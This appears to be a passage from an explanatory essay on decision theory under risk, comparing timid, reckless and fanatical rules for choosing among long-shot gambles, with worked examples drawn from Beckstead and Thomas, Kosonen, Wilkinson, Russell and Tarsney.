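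Beckstead and Thomas call a theory timid if a tiny drop in the probability of a payoff can sometimes outweigh any increase in its size. More exactly, however strictly one defines "tiny", there is a payoff and a pair of probabilities that close together such that the payoff at the higher probability is at least as good as any finite payoff at the lower one. They prove that every theory is timid, reckless or non-transitive:

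1. Start with any sure payoff.
2. If the theory isn't timid, some larger payoff at a slightly lower probability is better.
3. The same is true of the new gamble, and a finite number of such steps can bring the probability down to any positive level, however small.
4. If preferences are transitive, the last gamble is better than the sure payoff. This is true for every sure payoff and every positive probability, which is what recklessness means.

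All the rules below rank gambles by a numerical score, so they are transitive and must be timid or reckless. The table shows where each one would stop trading with the devil if a year of life counts as one unit of payoff.

| Rule | Last deal accepted | Chance that the ticket works | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, clipped at 10⁵ | 5 | 99.5% | timid |
| Median | 692 | 50.04% | timid |
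| Huber balance point, s = 1,000 | 692 | 50.04% | timid |
| Catoni balance point, s = 1,000 | 693 | 49.99% | reckless |
| Mean of quantiles, 4 parts | 1,385 | 25% | timid |
| Winsorizing or tail discounting, 0.1% at each end | 6,904 | 0.1% | timid |
| Median of averages, 10,000 draws | 9,572 | 0.007% | timid |
| Expected value, no ceiling | 50,000 | below 10⁻²¹ | reckless |

For prizes this large, Catoni's balance point grows roughly as the prize raised to the power p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of winning and is below one half. This exponent falls with p, and after deal 693 a tenfold larger prize no longer makes up for the lower chance. If the devil raised the prizes fast enough, the planner would keep accepting deals however small the chance of winning became.

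The tail discounter is timid by definition, but it can take large risks. It trades a sure year of life for a 99.9% chance of dying that night, because the ticket's chance of working is still just above its threshold. It then refuses the next deal, however large the prize. Beckstead and Thomas call this threshold timidity: a payoff with a probability just below the threshold is never better than one with a probability just above it, whatever their sizes. They consider this stranger than the timidity of a bounded utility function, and they doubt that any threshold could rule out all the objectionable long shots and no others.

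### What timidity costs

Beckstead and Thomas also argue against timidity with a machine that has a 10% chance of switching on and saving 1,000 people. Engineers can improve it so that it usually saves 10,000 people when it switches on, but 1% of those times it partly fails and saves only 999. Each further improvement multiplies the usual number by ten and reduces the number saved in a partial failure by one. Every improvement seems clearly worthwhile. A planner that clips utility at 10⁵ lives rejects the third, because it gains no utility from saving a million people instead of 100,000, and the improvement adds a 0.1% chance of saving one person fewer.

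The same thing happens at even odds. Suppose one coin toss gives either 10¹⁰ years of happy life or an hour of misery, and another gives either 10⁸⁰ years of happy life or an hour and one second of misery. If the utility of 10¹⁰ years is already close enough to the upper bound, a bounded planner chooses the first gamble to avoid the extra second. Kosonen describes the opposite case, in which a planner near its lower bound accepts a 50% chance of a vast number of additional unhappy lives in return for a 50% chance that one more person gets a lollipop. Trimming rules agree with expected value in these cases because none of the probabilities are small.

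A ceiling on total value also makes a planner's choices depend on how good the world already is. Suppose utility is 10⁵x/(10⁵ + x), where x is the value of everything that ever happens. Historians are 99% sure that the past was wonderful, in which case the total is 10⁷. There is a 1% chance that the records are fake and the total is 0. One project adds 100 if the records are right, and another adds 1 if they are fake. The first raises expected utility by 0.0097 and the second by 0.0100, so the planner picks a 1% chance of adding 1 over a 99% chance of adding 100. A planner that trims 0.1% from each end picks the first project. This example adds numbers to one that Beckstead and Thomas use to show that bounded utility can favor long shots too.

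Trimming can make a planner choose badly because of distant events it can't affect, when probabilities are close to the trimming threshold. Suppose a planner trims 0.1% from each end, and a galaxy it can't affect has a 0.0999999% chance of containing 1,000 happy lives. The planner can either create 10¹⁵ lives here in exactly the cases where that galaxy is inhabited, or create 1,000 lives here in other cases, with a total probability of 0.0000002%. With the second option, the probability of at least 1,000 lives somewhere is just over 0.1%, so trimming doesn't remove all of those cases. With the first, the probability of any lives at all stays just under 0.1%, so trimming removes every case with lives in it. The planner therefore chooses a trillionth as many lives at about a 500,000th of the probability. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every timid theory has some case like this.

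*On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) describes two ways to stop a known background from affecting a bounded planner's choices. One is to give n happy lives a utility of −2⁻ⁿ, which has a ceiling of 0. Adding the same number of lives to every outcome then multiplies all the expected utilities by the same factor, which preserves their order. But if unhappy lives count as negative values of n, the function has no floor, and the planner would accept 10 unhappy lives for certain to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of 30.

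The other way is to cap the utility of nearby events and the utility of distant events separately, and add the two. Distant events then don't affect how the planner ranks its local options, but no distant improvement, however large, can make up for a big enough loss nearby.

### Worse for someone and better for no one

Kosonen proves that if a planner serves many people and its utility is a bounded function of total well-being, it sometimes picks an option that is worse for one person and better for nobody.

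Suppose a total well-being of W has a utility of 100W/(100 + W), and Alice's utility is the same function of her own well-being. A safe option gives her a well-being of 10. A risky one gives her 30 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The risky option is better for Alice, with an expected utility of 11.5 against 9.1.

Now suppose there are also other people, whom the choice doesn't affect. Their well-being totals 1,000 on heads and 0 on tails. On heads, the risky option raises total well-being from 1,010 to 1,030, which adds only 0.16 to the planner's utility. On tails, it lowers that utility by 9.1. The planner therefore picks the safe option, which is worse for Alice and makes no difference to anyone else.

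Changing the formula for bounded utility doesn't help. Kosonen considers a coin toss that raises or lowers Alice's well-being by a fixed amount. If the planner judged the toss at least as good as no change at every level of total well-being, each equal step up would add at least as much utility as the one before, so utility would have no ceiling. If it judged no change at least as good as the toss at every level, each equal step down would lower utility by at least as much as the one before, so utility would have no floor. A planner whose utility has both a ceiling and a floor must therefore let other people's well-being affect how it ranks the toss against no change, even though the toss's value to Alice doesn't depend on their well-being.

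This result is awkward for utilitarians, because they often rely on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi proved that if each person's good and the overall good both follow expected utility theory, and what is better for everyone is better overall, then overall utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. With equal weights and no limit on the number of people, that sum has no upper bound.

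Kosonen adds that discounting small probabilities also conflicts with people's interests, so this objection doesn't favor trimming over bounds. Suppose a policy gives each of 10,000 people 1 unit, but each has an independent 0.05% chance of losing 10,000 instead. If each person trims 0.1% from each end of their own distribution, the policy scores 1 for everyone. But an average of five people lose, so the total averages about −40,000. Trimming the total barely changes that, so a planner that does this rejects a policy that everyone prefers.

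### The case for fanaticism

Some philosophers conclude that the planner should accept the long shots. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) compares two ways to donate $2,000. One charity would certainly prevent a death from malaria. The other studies how to compute with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. Donating to it has a minute chance of leading to a way to run infinitely many blissful lives on positronium. Wilkinson argues that the research is the better choice, however small the chance, and that a large enough finite number of lives would also justify it.

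This seems absurd to most people, but Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, jurors were equally likely to convict on fingerprint evidence whether the chance of a false positive was one in a hundred or one in a million. In another, many people rated an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm as no worse than one with no risk. These results weaken the intuition against fanaticism, but people who can't tell these probabilities apart may be no better at judging the devil's trades.

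Wilkinson's main arguments don't assume expected value theory. One is a version of the devil's deals. The one he considers most powerful starts from Tarsney's result that enough uncertainty about background value can make a long shot stochastically dominate a safe option. Suppose a planner would refuse a long shot if it knew how much value there was in the ancient Indus Valley, whatever the amount. If the planner is uncertain enough about that amount, the long shot dominates and the planner must accept it, even though it knows that it would refuse after years of archaeology, whatever the findings. Wilkinson thinks ignoring that knowledge is more absurd than being a fanatic.

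Russell replies that fanatics break the same rule, which says that if one option would be no better than another whatever the answer to some question, it is no better now. Consider two independent St. Petersburg games, one of which pays slightly more. The higher-paying game stochastically dominates the other, so it is better before either is played. But any prize it pays will be finite, and a fanatic would rather have a ticket for the ordinary game than any finite prize. So whatever the higher-paying game turns out to pay, it is no better than the other.

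Kosonen describes a money pump based on this. A fanatic holds a ticket for the better game. Once the fanatic learns its prize, a trader will offer a ticket to the ordinary game in exchange for the prize plus $100. The fanatic knows it will accept, whatever the prize, so it pays $50 in advance to prevent the offer. It could have kept the better game for free by refusing both the $50 payment and the trade.

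Russell finds the same pattern in an argument from distant events. The argument assumes Separability, the principle that adding the same distant prospect to two options never changes which is better. Separability leads to fanaticism if a much higher chance of many more happy lives is always better. But it also contradicts stochastic dominance when only the number of happy lives matters.

Let W be the number of lives in a St. Petersburg game, and toss an extra fair coin. Lottery X gives 1 life on heads and 2W − 1 on tails. Lottery Y swaps these payoffs. Each has the same probability distribution as W − 1, so W is better than either. By Separability, two copies of W, one here and one in a distant galaxy, are better than X here and Y there. But X and Y always add up to 2W, the same total as the two copies of W.

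These principles are consistent and support fanaticism when restricted to simple cases, but count against it when applied without that restriction. Russell doesn't claim to know which view is right, but notes that a bounded utility function satisfies both stochastic dominance and the rule Wilkinson relies on. Trimming rules satisfy stochastic dominance, given a suitable tie-breaker, but violate the other rule even in simple cases, as when an agent that discounts the tails turns down free information.

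Fanaticism has stranger consequences if infinite payoffs are possible. A fanatic prefers even a tiny chance, such as one in a trillion, of some vast finite good to any given sure finite good. An infinite good is better still, so a fanatic prefers any chance of one, however small, to every finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are almost certain that infinite value is impossible. If these descendants were fanatics, they would probably spend nearly everything on looking for infinite value instead of building a utopia.

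It may be impossible to reject every long shot. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) argues that a ban on all long shots conflicts with three plausible principles: preferences never run in a circle, a minimal form of dominance holds, and for any outcome, a better one and a worse one are possible. He adds that arguing for even a weak form of fanaticism requires more controversial premises.

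Uncertainty about the right utility function can also reintroduce fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas show that if an agent applies expected utility theory to moral uncertainty, and adopts any ranking shared by all the theories it takes seriously, its utility function is a weighted sum of those theories' utility functions. The sum is unbounded if any of those functions is unbounded. Suppose a designer gives a weight of 99.9% to utility clipped at 10⁵ and 0.1% to unbounded utility. Action A is worth 1 under both. Action B is worth 0.1 under the first and 1,000 under the second, so its weighted total is about 1.1 and the planner chooses B.
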